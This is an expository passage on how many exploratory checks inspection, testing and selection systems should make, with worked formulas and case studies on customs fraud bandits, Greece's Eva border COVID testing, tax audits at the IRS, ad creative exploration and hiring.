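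A decision tree sorts the transactions into groups with similar expected earnings, and each group serves as one arm. To choose an arm, the method approximates Thompson sampling with many versions of the prediction model, for example 100. Each new label has a 50 per cent chance of being used to update each version, so the versions differ where labels are few. For each investigation, the method picks one version at random and chooses the arm with that version's highest prediction.

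The researchers ran the method on 284,807 real transactions from two days, 492 of them fraudulent, and allowed one investigation every 800 seconds. About 67 per cent of its investigations found fraud, as did 72 per cent in a variant that also used unlabelled transactions to form groups. Two standard models reached 46 and 38 per cent. These models had trained on an initial 20,000 transactions, whereas the bandit updated after every label, so the comparison mixes the benefit of exploring with the benefit of updating. Testing a greedy rule with the same tree and the same updates would have shown how much of the improvement came from exploring.

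Soemers and colleagues also built a test with fraudsters who adapt. Whenever a system caught a fraudster, a simulator banned the card and created a new fraudster. Those who escaped stayed, so the types of fraud that the system missed became more common. They created 25 datasets against each of five systems, then replayed all 125 to every system. On average, 39 per cent of the bandit's investigations found fraud, compared with 8 and 5 per cent for the standard models.

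Every method did worse against fraudsters who had adapted. XGBoost, a standard model, found fraud in 18 per cent of its investigations when the fraudsters had faced random checks, but in only 3 per cent when they had adapted to XGBoost. The bandit's rate fell from 55 per cent against the first group to 35 per cent against fraudsters who had adapted to it. These tests were replays, so the fraudsters could not react again to the system under test.

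### Detecting change with few labels

Recent work looks for ways to notice drift without many extra labels. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026), which identifies devices from their network traffic, varies the amount of labelling with the amount of drift:

labelling rate = maximum rate × (cases flagged as drifted now / most ever flagged in one period)

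This cut the share of traffic that needed labels from 0.1 to 0.083 per cent. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, fell slightly, from 0.897 to 0.893. The detector works on unlabelled traffic, so the rule has the same weakness as ADAPT's drift score. If outcomes change while the cases look the same, the rule may reduce labelling when the office needs more.

Pyeon and colleagues use labels to search for local drift. They spend part of each round's 20 labels near past cases where the model made large errors, and the rest in regions that have gone longest without a check. (They call the first part exploitation, but it has nothing to do with yield.) The method then tracks a running average of how far the spread of errors exceeds its normal level:

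new average = 0.2 × max(0, current spread − normal spread) + 0.8 × old average

It raises an alarm when this average passes a limit set to give one false alarm in 200 rounds. In simulations, the method detected sudden drift 39 per cent faster than random sampling.

Weak local drift remained hard to detect. When a change affected 1 per cent of the input space and was three times as large as the ordinary noise, detection took 16 to 19 rounds with a 20 per cent exploration share. When the change was only as large as the noise, detection took 105 to 120 rounds, or more than 2,000 labels. A port making 20 exploratory inspections a week would need over two years to notice such a change, and would have a false alarm about every four years. Pyeon and colleagues recommend exploration shares of 20 to 50 per cent, but their labels earn no revenue, so those shares do not apply to an office that depends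 on revenue from its inspections.

Where an office places its exploratory checks seems to matter most when it has few of them. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) studies a learner that must explore at set times and restarts when it detects a change. Over 50,000 choices, checking the options in fixed rotation led to nearly the same regret (3,055) as letting a bandit rule decide where to check (3,083). With a smaller exploration budget, the bandit rule detected 6 to 24 per cent more changes and did about 16 and 9 per cent better in the two longest runs. This fits the customs results, where random exploration did nearly as well as the elaborate rules when exploration got a tenth of a large budget.

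### A formula for the number of exploratory inspections

A simple model shows what the right amount of exploration depends on. Suppose an office makes m exploratory inspections a week.

- Each costs g, the yield that the office gives up by not making a greedy inspection instead.
- New fraud patterns arise at a rate of h per week.
- Each new pattern loses the office L a week until an exploratory inspection finds it.
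- Each exploratory inspection has a probability q of finding a given pattern.

With m inspections a week, a pattern survives for 1/(mq) weeks on average and loses L/(mq) in that time. The average weekly cost is therefore

gm + hL/(mq)

More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when one more inspection costs exactly what it saves, so that g = hL/(m²q), which gives

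m = √(hL/(gq))

Let g be $50, L be $20,000 and q be 0.002, with one new pattern every 26 weeks, so h = 1/26. Then m is about 88.

| Exploratory inspections a week | Yield given up | Loss to undiscovered patterns | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | $1,100 | $17,483 | $18,583 |
| 44 | $2,200 | $8,741 | $10,941 |
| 88 | $4,400 | $4,371 | $8,771 |
| 176 | $8,800 | $2,185 | $10,985 |

Setting m to half or twice its best value raises the total cost by only about 25 per cent, so rough estimates are good enough. Because the best m grows with the square root of L, an office that overestimates L by a factor of four explores only twice as much as it should. With a better exploring rule, the office should explore less. If the rule raises q from 0.002 to 0.008, the best m falls to 44 and the total cost halves.

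The office can estimate g by taking its model's scores for the items at the bottom of the greedy list and subtracting what an exploratory inspection earns on average. The other quantities are harder to estimate because past records contain only the patterns that somebody found. Estimates of h and L from those records will tend to be too low.

The formula gives a number of exploratory inspections, so their share depends on the budget. For an office with 1,000 inspections a week, 88 is about 9 per cent. A port with 100 a week could not treat g as constant, because each further exploratory inspection would displace a better greedy one. If the first displaced inspection would have earned $50 and each further one $2 more than the last, the best number of exploratory inspections would be about 50.

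The model also assumes that one find ends the loss. If the model needs r finds before it recognises a pattern, the formula becomes √(rhL/(gq)), so a pattern that takes four finds doubles the number of inspections. And it assumes that patterns last until exploration finds them. Some end by themselves, and others come to light through tip-offs. If this happens to each pattern at a rate of d per week, the best number is

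m = √(hL/(gq)) − d/q

or zero if the result is negative. With the same figures, patterns that would otherwise last ten weeks justify about 38 exploratory inspections, and patterns that last less than about six weeks justify none. Countries M and N may have been in a similar position, with so few lasting new patterns that greedy selection did best in the tests by Mai and colleagues.

### Fraudsters who react

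The formula assumes that inspections do not affect h, L or q. This may hold for changes in supply routes, but it does not hold for the behavior of people trying to avoid inspection. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes the sudden, natural drift that follows changes to a sales platform from the gradual drift that fraudsters cause, and calls for methods that can tell them apart.

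If officers find a scheme and its organisers start another, then faster discovery raises h. Suppose one group runs a single scheme at a time and needs w weeks to devise a replacement. The scheme is then active for a fraction 1/(1 + wmq) of the time, and the office's weekly cost is

gm + L/(1 + wmq)

With the earlier values for g, L and q, the best number of exploratory inspections is about 68 if the group needs 26 weeks and about 99 if it needs four. If it needs less than about nine days, the best number is zero. Finding the scheme would still save up to about $25,000, but only one exploratory inspection in 500 finds it, so the average saving per inspection is less than its $50 cost. This calculation leaves out deterrence. A group that expects to lose each scheme within weeks may give up, and both formulas would then understate the value of exploration.

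Fraudsters can also lower q by moving to where the office looks least. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. For an order of value v, with an investigation cost c and a cost f for troubling an honest customer, it investigates when the probability of fraud exceeds

(profit on the order + c + f) / (v + f)

if a missed fraud loses the order's value less the profit. With a profit of $50 on a $500 order, c = $5 and f = $20, the cut-off is about 14 per cent. Fraudsters probe such a system for gaps, and their orders tend to collect just below the cut-off. FraudFox therefore gives labels more weight in training the closer they lie to it, and it gradually forgets old ones.

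Forgetting old labels is also risky. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* reports that fraudsters sometimes retry old schemes to see whether they still fail. A port that has stopped inspecting for last year's scheme and given its labels from that scheme less and less weight could again lose L a week to it.

An office could also aim its exploration just below the cut-off, which would raise q as long as the fraudsters stayed there, but they could move further down once they noticed. Uniform random inspection finds less at first, but it leaves them no safer kind of goods to move to. This is a reason to keep part of the exploration share random even when another rule finds more.

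## Choosing in batches while results are still pending

Most selection rules assume that the office sees each label before it chooses the next case. A port that draws up a list of 100 inspections every morning has to choose all of them before it sees any of their labels. If the results come from a laboratory, the port may have to finish Tuesday's list before Monday's labels arrive.

### A batch of 100 and one uncertain group

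The port with four groups of goods had estimated fraud rates of 0.60 for group A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.35 for group C, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Adding two standard deviations to each estimate gives an upper confidence bound of 0.75 for C and 0.70 for A. If the officers inspect one consignment at a time, they open one from C and, if it is clean, return to A. If they score the whole day's arrivals at once, every consignment from C ranks above every consignment from A. If at least 100 from C have arrived, they fill the entire list, and the port expects 35 finds instead of the 60 it would expect from A.

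The port would learn very little from most of the 100 labels. On average, the first ten would remove about two-thirds of the variance in C's estimate, and the last fifty only about 4 per cent.

Greedy selection can fill a list with near-duplicates too. Suppose 100 containers rely on the same certificate of origin, which is forged with probability 0.4, and all other goods have a fraud rate of 0.35. Opening all 100 yields 40 finds on average, more than any other list, but the port learns no more than it would from opening one. If the officers could open one in the morning and choose the other 99 inspections afterwards, they would expect

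0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 99 × 0.35 = 60.8 finds.

An office that can hold goods for a few hours may therefore gain a lot by splitting its day into two rounds.

Thompson sampling spreads the list if it makes a new draw for each place, which gives C about 13 of the 100 places. If it makes one draw for the whole list, C gets all 100 places about 13 per cent of the time. Gradient-embedding selection avoids near-copies directly, but it does not account for pending labels.

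Suppose the results take two days. On Tuesday the port's estimates are the same as on Monday, so it fills a second list with C when it chooses by upper bound. The port has then committed 200 inspections to C before seeing any labels, and expects 50 fewer finds than from A.

One remedy is a *pseudo-update*. Each time the port puts a consignment on the list, it updates the estimate as if the result had come back and exactly matched the current rate. For C, that means adding 0.35 of a fraud and 0.65 of a clean consignment. The estimated rate stays at 0.35, but the standard deviation shrinks and the score falls.

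| Consignments from C already listed | Score for C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.66 |

After two consignments from C, group A has the higher score. A's score also falls as the list grows, but slowly, and the finished list has four consignments from C and 96 from A. On Tuesday the four pending results still count, so all 100 places go to A. Over the two days, the port gives up one expected find instead of 50. The drawback is that this method reacts late to good results, so if all four consignments from C prove fraudulent, the officers will have missed the chance to list more of them on Tuesday.

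### Eva at the Greek border

Greece faced this problem in the summer of 2020, when it reopened its borders with too few COVID-19 tests for everyone who arrived. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it worked. (Hamsa Bastani also helped to develop Greedy-First.)

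In August and September, Eva processed forms from about 42,000 households a day, and border staff tested about 17 per cent of those that arrived. Only about two in 1,000 travellers tested positive. The aim was to find infected people who had no symptoms, so each positive test served that aim and also added a labelled data point. Laboratories took up to 48 hours to return results, and Eva had to fix each day's allocation of tests in advance.

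**Grouping travellers.** Each household submitted a form at least 24 hours before arrival, with its country and region of origin and the age group and gender of the person who filled it in. These details define more than 500,000 possible types of traveller, so the team began with one type per country. Each week it looked for groups with more infections than their country's average, using lasso regression, which sets the weights of uninformative features to zero. If Madrid was such a group, for example, the team split Spain into two types, Madrid and the rest. Age and gender never helped, probably because the form recorded them for only one person in each household.

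**Estimating infection rates.** Eva used the latest 14 days of available results and discarded older ones. Many countries had few recent tests, and their raw rates were so noisy that assuming nobody was infected would have given a smaller average error. The team therefore used *empirical Bayes*, which pulls each type's rate towards a shared average:

estimate = (S × average rate + positives) / (S + tests)

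S is the weight given to the shared average, measured in tests. Eva estimated both S and the average from the data, separately for each of three categories of country with different travel restrictions. Suppose S is 300 and the average is 0.2 per cent. A country with one positive in 50 tests has a raw rate of 2 per cent, but its estimate is 0.46 per cent. With 5,000 tests, the country's own results would almost entirely determine its estimate.

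**Ranking the types.** Eva ranked types by an *optimistic Gittins index*, an approximation to the Gittins index that is easier to compute. The version that Eva used looks one step ahead and assumes that one more test would reveal a type's exact rate. The index g satisfies

g = (1 − γ) × m + γ × E[max(g, r)]

where m is the estimated rate, r is the unknown true rate and γ is the discount factor. For example, take a type whose true rate is 1 per cent with probability 0.1 and 0.1 per cent otherwise. Its estimated rate is 0.19 per cent, but with γ = 0.9 its index is 0.57 per cent. It therefore ranks above a type known to have a rate of 0.5 per cent.

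**Allocating the tests.** Eva built each day's allocation one test at a time.

1. Reduce the weight of each type's evidence, typically to between 10 and 50 per cent, in case infection rates had changed or the shared average misled.
2. Make one pseudo-update for every test whose result is still pending.
3. Find the type with the highest index that still has untested travellers, and assign it a test at the port with the most tests left.
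4. Make a pseudo-update for that type, recalculate its index and return to step 3 until the tests or the travellers run out.
5. At each port, choose the required number of travellers of each type at random.

The port rule in step 3 conserves tests where they are scarce. Travellers from Germany arrived all over Greece, while those from North Macedonia came through only a few points of entry. By testing Germans where capacity was plentiful, Eva could save tests elsewhere for rarer types of traveller. Eva had only minutes to produce each allocation, so an exact optimisation could have taken too long.

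The companion paper *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, shows how much the pseudo-updates mattered on 1 September. One type of traveller had an estimated 2.89 infections per 1,000 and another had an estimated 0.54. With pseudo-updates, the algorithm tested nearly all of the riskier type and very few of the safer one. Without them, it would have tested about 30 per cent of the riskier type and more than half of the safer one.

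Port capacities depended on 32 laboratories. Before the launch, the team used a separate optimisation model to assign ports to laboratories. It accounted for distance, the kind of swab each laboratory could process and the falling value of extra tests at a port, since the first tests go to the riskiest travellers. It also limited planned use to 80 per cent of each laboratory's capacity, so that a busy day would not delay results.

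The team adjusted the weight in step 1 so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight. It says this is roughly enough to distinguish a rate of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent with high probability, which seems optimistic. If officials treated two or more positives in 500 tests as a sign of high risk, they would miss a type at 0.5 per cent about 29 per cent of the time and wrongly flag one at 0.1 per cent about 9 per cent of the time.

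### How many infections Eva found

Nobody ran a second border with a different rule, so Bastani and colleagues estimated what other rules would have found from Eva's own results. For each type and day, they calculated

estimated finds = Eva's finds × (other rule's chance of testing the type / Eva's chance)

Suppose Eva tested 80 per cent of one type and found eight infections, and tested 5 per cent of another and found one infection. A rule that tested 20 per cent of each would have found an estimated two infections in the first type and four in the second. Like the reweighting of loan records, this method works only for types that Eva had some chance of testing.

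| Other rule | Eva's finds relative to it, August–September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 times | 1.36 times |
| Cases per head in the country of origin | 1.45 times | 1.09 times |
| Deaths per head | 1.37 times | 1.13 times |
| Share of tests positive | 1.25 times | 1.14 times |

Eva's advantage over random testing was largest when tests were scarcest. At some points in the peak season, Eva found two to four times as many infections. The advantage shrank in October, when fewer people travelled and border staff could test about 31 per cent of arrivals. If staff could test every arrival, all the rules would find the same infections.

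These ratios are modelled counterfactuals, which assume that the same people would have travelled and Greece would have imposed the same travel restrictions under any of the rules. The team also had to estimate how many people filed a form but never arrived, and it left out the most extreme weights. It treated each country as a single type, so the estimates could be wrong in either direction if infection rates within a country differed by port. If Eva concentrated tests on a country's riskiest regions, the estimates would overstate what random testing could find and so understate Eva's advantage.

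Greece's own test results were valuable because public epidemic figures predicted almost nothing about which countries' travellers had high infection rates. Models trained on the public figures scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the identity of the country raised the score to 0.62. Reported cases also typically lagged infections among travellers by about nine days.

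These results don't isolate the benefit of exploration. The companion paper attributes the whole gain over the public-data rules to learning from recent tests, but greedy selection would have learned from them too. Part of the gap may also be due to Eva giving priority to the types at the top of its ranking, whereas the public-data rules spread tests in proportion to risk. The missing comparison is between Eva and a greedy rule with the same types, estimates and port limits, retrained only on the results that it would have collected.

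Bastani and colleagues estimate how far Eva departed from greedy selection. After a spike in August, about 40 per cent of its tests went to travellers outside the group with the highest estimated rates. The average estimated rate among those tested was about 20 per cent lower than under greedy selection, so many of these tests went to types of medium risk. Both figures probably overstate deliberate exploration, because the greedy benchmark ignored the limits on testing at each port. Some low-risk travellers were tested only because they landed where capacity was plentiful, and a greedy rule under the same limits would have tested many of them too.

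The main argument for exploring at the border is therefore that infection rates could jump within days, and a greedy system would have had no recent results for types it had stopped testing. The team gives this as its reason for exploring, but did not measure how many infections a greedy system would have missed.

### Exploration in advertising

Several companies have recently published the exploration rules of systems that earn revenue. Most of these systems choose which version of an advertisement to show. They can show the same version thousands of times, so a version resembles a slot-machine arm more than a consignment does, and one wasted display costs very little.

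*PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Pinterest uses to choose among versions of an advertisement. The system uses epsilon-greedy selection, but the paper does not give the value of ε. In a live test, the system raised the share of advertisements that users clicked by 3.09 per cent compared with a simple global rule. This gain came from the whole system, which also included a new prediction model and a penalty for tall images.

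Hao and colleagues also retrained the model without the exploration data, keeping the amount of training data the same. One measure of accuracy improved on the old rule by 0.171 per cent with the exploration data and 0.164 per cent without it, so exploration accounted for about 4 per cent of a small gain. The test used logged production data, and if most of the logged displays were of top-scoring versions, it would be a poor test of accuracy on versions that the system had rarely shown.

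Airbnb uses randomised displays to train a model that chooses cover photos for homes. More than 90 per cent of the photos had never served as covers, so the company had no direct record of how guests responded to them. Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *OptiCover* that the model correctly picked the more-clicked photo in 68 per cent of pairs, compared with 57 per cent for the host's own choice. They attribute the system's success mainly to its choice of candidate photos and its checks that a photo represents the home.

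Delayed results also cause problems in advertising and recommendation. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a deployed system that spreads its first batch evenly over the candidates, then uses Thompson sampling to shift later batches towards likely winners. On Roblox, a gaming platform that chooses thumbnails for its games, data take three to seven hours to arrive. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why this delay is a problem under the usual starting belief, that a new thumbnail's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A random draw from that range beats a well-measured rival at 9 per cent about 91 per cent of the time, so the new thumbnail would get most of the traffic until the first results came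 in.

Their solution is to set the starting belief so that the new thumbnail beats the current best with a chosen probability. In a 20-day live test, the rate at which users went on to play a game for a minimum time rose by 0.20 per cent with the probability set to 3 per cent, and by 0.19 per cent with it set to 10 per cent. The old system discarded all past data whenever a new thumbnail arrived, so some of the gain probably came from keeping those data. New thumbnails won equally often at both settings. Roblox chose 10 per cent partly because developers could see the exploration on their dashboards.

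The clearest figure for how much exploration reduces immediate performance comes from Roblox's advertising system. Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, replayed logged requests to compare ways of shortlisting advertisements. Thompson sampling raised the predicted rate at which users entered the advertised game by 8.14 per cent over a random choice of one version per campaign. Ranking by the estimated average, without exploration, raised it by 9.51 per cent. Exploration therefore reduced the gain by 1.37 percentage points, but the replay could not measure its benefit because the new labels never changed a later choice. Roblox deployed the exploring version after a live test.

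## Measurement and fairness as further aims

So far, we have valued a label only for what it adds to later yield. Many public agencies also need labels to estimate how much fraud or error there is among all cases. A selection rule that finds a great deal of unpaid tax can still be of little use for this estimate.

Suppose a tax agency receives 1,000 returns and can audit 50. Its model marks 100 as risky, and each of these understates its tax by $4,000. Among the other 900, one in 20 understates its tax by $10,000 and the rest are correct. Under greedy selection, the agency audits 50 of the risky returns and recovers $200,000. The average understatement is $4,000 in the audited returns but $850 across all 1,000. The agency also learns nothing about the other 900 returns, which account for more than half of the missing tax.

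### Two kinds of tax audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate audits for revenue and for measurement, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Operational audits go to returns whose filers seem likely to owe more tax. The National Research Program audits a random sample, historically about 15,000 returns a year, drawn separately from classes of taxpayer defined by income and tax credits. The IRS uses this sample to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. At the time of the study, the estimate was $441 billion.

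The random audits also train a scoring model that helps to choose the operational audits. The operational audits bring in money, but the IRS doesn't use their labels to train that model or to estimate misreported individual income. Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS staff, asked whether a single set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the tax gap.

The simulation used the random audits from 2006 to 2014, between about 12,800 and 15,600 a year, as the whole population of taxpayers. In each simulated year, a rule could choose 600 returns from a random 80 per cent of that year's audits. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used 500 items of information from each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would find. Audit results arrived a year late, so every rule chose at random in the first two years, and the choices for 2008 relied only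 on results from 2006. The simulation ran 20 times with different 80 per cent samples.

Each rule also had to estimate the average amount that an audit would find across the population. Greedy selection, upper confidence bounds and epsilon-greedy selection averaged the model's predictions over all returns, audited or not. This estimate can be badly off if the model has learned mostly from suspicious returns. The team's method, *adaptive bin sampling*, uses predictions to choose which returns to audit but bases its estimate only on audit results.

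### Weighting audits by their chance of selection

Adaptive bin sampling weights each result by 1/p, where p is the return's chance of selection, just as a lender can reweight its loan records. Statisticians call this *Horvitz–Thompson weighting*:

estimated average = (sum of r / p over the audited returns) / N

where r is the amount that an audit found and N is the number of returns in the population. A return enters the sum with probability p and then adds r/p, so on average it adds exactly r. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning right on average over many repetitions, provided that every return had some chance of selection.

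Suppose the agency with 1,000 returns picks 40 of the risky ones at random and 10 of the ordinary ones. Each risky return has a 40 per cent chance of selection, so each one audited counts as 2.5 returns. Each ordinary return has a 1 in 90 chance, so each one audited counts as 90. The table compares this with other ways of using the 50 audits. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate, and the true value is $850.

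| Choice of audits | Average tax found | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 risky | $200,000 | no valid estimate |
| 40 risky, 10 ordinary | $165,000 | $620 |
| 25 risky, 25 ordinary | $112,500 | $390 |
| 50 at random from all returns | $42,500 | $320 |

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one year. With ten ordinary audits, there is a 60 per cent chance that none finds any unpaid tax, and the estimate is then $400. If one of them finds $10,000, which happens about 32 per cent of the time, that return counts 90 times and the estimate rises to $1,300. The estimates average $850 over many repetitions, but no single estimate is close to that figure.

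In the version of adaptive bin sampling that earned the most, each year's 600 audits are chosen as follows.

1. Audit the 480 returns with the highest predictions. Their selection is certain, so each counts only as itself.
2. Convert the other predictions into scores that rise steeply with the predicted amount. With predictions scaled from 0 to 1, the score is exp(5 × prediction), which makes the highest possible score about 148 times the lowest.
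3. Sort the returns into bins with similar scores.
4. For each of the remaining 120 audits, draw a bin with a probability proportional to its average score, subject to a minimum of 2.5 per cent. Then pick a return from that bin at random.
5. When the results arrive, weight each one by its chance of selection, and retrain the model.

If a bin holds 5,000 returns and has a 25 per cent chance of being chosen at each draw, it gets 30 audits on average, and each result counts as about 167 returns. At the minimum chance of 2.5 per cent, it would get three, each counting as about 1,667. Raising the minimum or making the scores less steep gives a steadier estimate but finds less tax.

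### Yield and error in the tax study

The table shows the best settings from the study. The average error is how far the estimates, averaged over the runs, were from the truth, so it measures bias. The spread is the standard deviation of the estimates from run to run. The typical error (the root mean square) reflects both, but it doesn't follow exactly from them because the study averaged the measures in different ways. An audit counts as "no change" if it finds less than $200.

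| Rule | Yield | Average error | Spread | Typical error | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| Upper confidence bound | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 20.9% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy, 10% random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

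Greedy selection earned more than three times as much as random choice, but its population estimate was off by 16.4 per cent on average. Adaptive bin sampling almost eliminated this bias and gave up $2.1 million over nine years, or about $390 per audit. (Its average error of 0.4 per cent is not evidence that it is less biased than random choice. Both methods are unbiased by design, and chance can explain the difference.)

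However, its estimates had about 12 times the variance of those from greedy selection. In a single year, the biased estimate from greedy selection would usually be closer to the truth. Another version of bin sampling reduced the spread to 24.5 per cent and earned $40.5 million, but its typical error was still 26.8 per cent.

Epsilon-greedy selection had the lowest typical error, lower even than that of 600 random audits, because its model also used data from earlier years. Estimating the average from its random audits alone would remove the bias in principle, but with only about 60 of these a year, the spread rose to 37.4 per cent.

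The case for an unbiased estimate is strongest when an agency combines many years or has to defend its margin of error. Chance errors partly cancel when the agency averages several years, while a bias in one direction remains. The agency can also estimate the size of chance errors from its own audits, but Henderson and colleagues could measure the model's bias only because they had audit results for every return, which no agency has in practice. US budget guidance from 2018 required "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments, which Henderson and colleagues interpret as unbiased. Later guidance gave agencies more discretion.

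An agency that only needs the best guess for one year might reasonably prefer the epsilon-greedy estimate. But if the estimate's bias changed from year to year, officials could mistake the change for a trend in tax evasion.

The results don't establish that greedy selection earns the most, because its confidence interval overlapped those of the other learning rules. The overlap doesn't show that the rules are equally good either. Every rule ran on the same 20 samples, so comparing two rules' yields within each run would be a sharper test. Even that test would cover only one nine-year history, since any two runs shared about 80 per cent of their returns.

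Greedy selection also started with 1,200 random audits from the first two years. Henderson and colleagues attribute its success partly to noisy results and changes in the mix of returns, which supplied variety without deliberate exploration. They warn that this variety may not be enough in a larger population. On a second dataset, a census survey where the task was to find people with high incomes, the upper-confidence rule earned the most. The researchers think this is because the survey data were less noisy and changed less over time.

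They also tried Thompson sampling on the survey data. Its choices are random, so in principle an agency could use Horvitz–Thompson weights with it. But when the team simulated the choices 1,000 times at each step to estimate everyone's chance of selection, about 75 per cent of the estimates were zero, and an estimate of zero gives no usable weight.

Keeping the two kinds of audit separate also reduces revenue. Training the forest only on the random audits lowered total yield by between $1.3 million and $6.2 million. The IRS might therefore find more unpaid tax if it also trained its scoring model on operational audits, as long as it corrected for how it chose them.

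### Why optimism favoured high incomes

The upper-confidence rule selected people with higher incomes for audit than greedy selection did, but it did not find more tax. It scored each return by adding the forest's average prediction to a bonus for the variance among the trees. High-income returns tend to need larger corrections, and the model's errors for them are larger too.

Suppose the trees predict that a small business owes $5,000, with little variation between them. For a millionaire, they predict $4,500 on average, with a standard deviation of $2,000. A bonus of one standard deviation raises the millionaire's score to $6,500, which ranks the millionaire first. If the predictions vary because a few millionaires owe huge sums and most owe nothing, the bonus mostly rewards aleatoric uncertainty, which further audits can't remove.

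Henderson and colleagues suggest other possible causes. The model has fewer high-income returns to learn from, and it may lack the information to separate honest returns from dishonest ones. Random audits may also miss sophisticated evasion. In that case the labels are too low, and the comparison shows only that optimism didn't find more of the tax that these audits can detect.

Greedy selection with the random forest also chose richer taxpayers than greedy selection with a simpler linear model, which the team used as a rough stand-in for part of the current IRS system. Both forest-based rules audited more people with incomes above $1 million and often chose people with lower incomes whose businesses or farms took in more than $200,000. Changing the model can therefore unintentionally shift the burden of audits onto different taxpayers.

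### Random audits since the study

The number of random audits, about 15,000 a year, was already falling when Henderson and colleagues wrote. As of December 2024, the IRS still audited a random group each year, according to *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024), a proposal from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS office that represents taxpayers.

The agency had grown to about 100,000 staff, but 19 per cent of them had left by October 2025 (Tax Policy Center, 2026). Audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. These figures don't show how many random audits remain, but with fewer auditors, each random audit is more likely to displace one that would have brought in money.

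Good measurement is still scarce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimates in GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) that tax fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The upper figure is about 2.6 times the lower one. (Fraud is a narrower category than the tax gap, which also includes honest mistakes.)

### Interviews as queries

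In hiring, an interview is a query, and its label is whether the firm hires the applicant. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their written applications alone. About 10 per cent of the interviews led to a hire, meaning an offer that the applicant accepted.

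The researchers trained a logistic model on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then used it to choose from the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. One version always chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired and retrained after every 100 applications. They call it supervised learning, and it is greedy selection in the terms used here. The other used an upper confidence bound:

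score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × distinctiveness

Distinctiveness measures how far an applicant's features lie from the average, with more weight on features that vary little in the training data. An applicant with an unusual degree gets a larger bonus than one who resembles hundreds of past interviewees. Unlike the tree variance in the tax study, this bonus doesn't rise just because outcomes are noisy.

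Each method selected as many people as the recruiters had interviewed. *Hiring yield* is the share of the people selected who would be hired if interviewed.

| Who chose the interviews | Hiring yield | Black or Hispanic share | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Upper confidence bound | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

About 13 per cent of applicants were Black or Hispanic. Supervised learning gave them less than half the share of interviews that recruiters did, while the upper-confidence rule gave them more than twice the recruiters' share. The researchers did not program the rule to favour these groups. It gave them slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because they were rarer in the data and partly because of other features.

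The recruiters' 10 per cent is an observed rate, but the other two yields are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated these yields by weighting the applicants who did have interviews, much as in the tax study. If a model would choose 40 mathematics graduates with similar records and recruiters had interviewed four of them, each of the four would count as ten.

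This works only if the four graduates were no better than the other 36 in ways missing from the data. Recruiters didn't meet applicants before deciding, and the hiring software usually hid cover letters and the layout of CVs. But recruiters did see some details that the model lacked, such as the name of a university instead of its rank.

The firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, which let the researchers test for hidden differences. After adjusting for the type of job, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 per cent more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, the applicants passed by stricter recruiters should have been more likely to get the job, but they weren't.

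The researchers then looked at applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. This supports the ranking without relying on weights. It doesn't fully support the figures of 32 and 27 per cent, because some of the models' choices may have been applicants whom even a lenient recruiter would reject.

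A hire is also an imperfect measure of quality, since it depends on interviewers, whose judgement may be biased. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 people in their training data. Among the few hires with ratings, those whom recruiters favoured did no better at work, but there was some evidence that those with high model scores performed better.

### Did exploration improve later choices?

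Both models did far better than recruiters, but exploration doesn't explain that improvement. Supervised learning yielded an estimated five or so more hires per 100 interviews than the upper-confidence rule, and the study period was too short to show whether the upper-confidence rule would eventually make up the difference.

In the November 2024 revision, Li and colleagues report no sign that either model learned during the 16 months. The estimated yield of supervised learning seemed to fall until the two models' yields were about equal, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a difference. The models also had limited opportunity to learn. If a model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could add labels for only those five to its training data.

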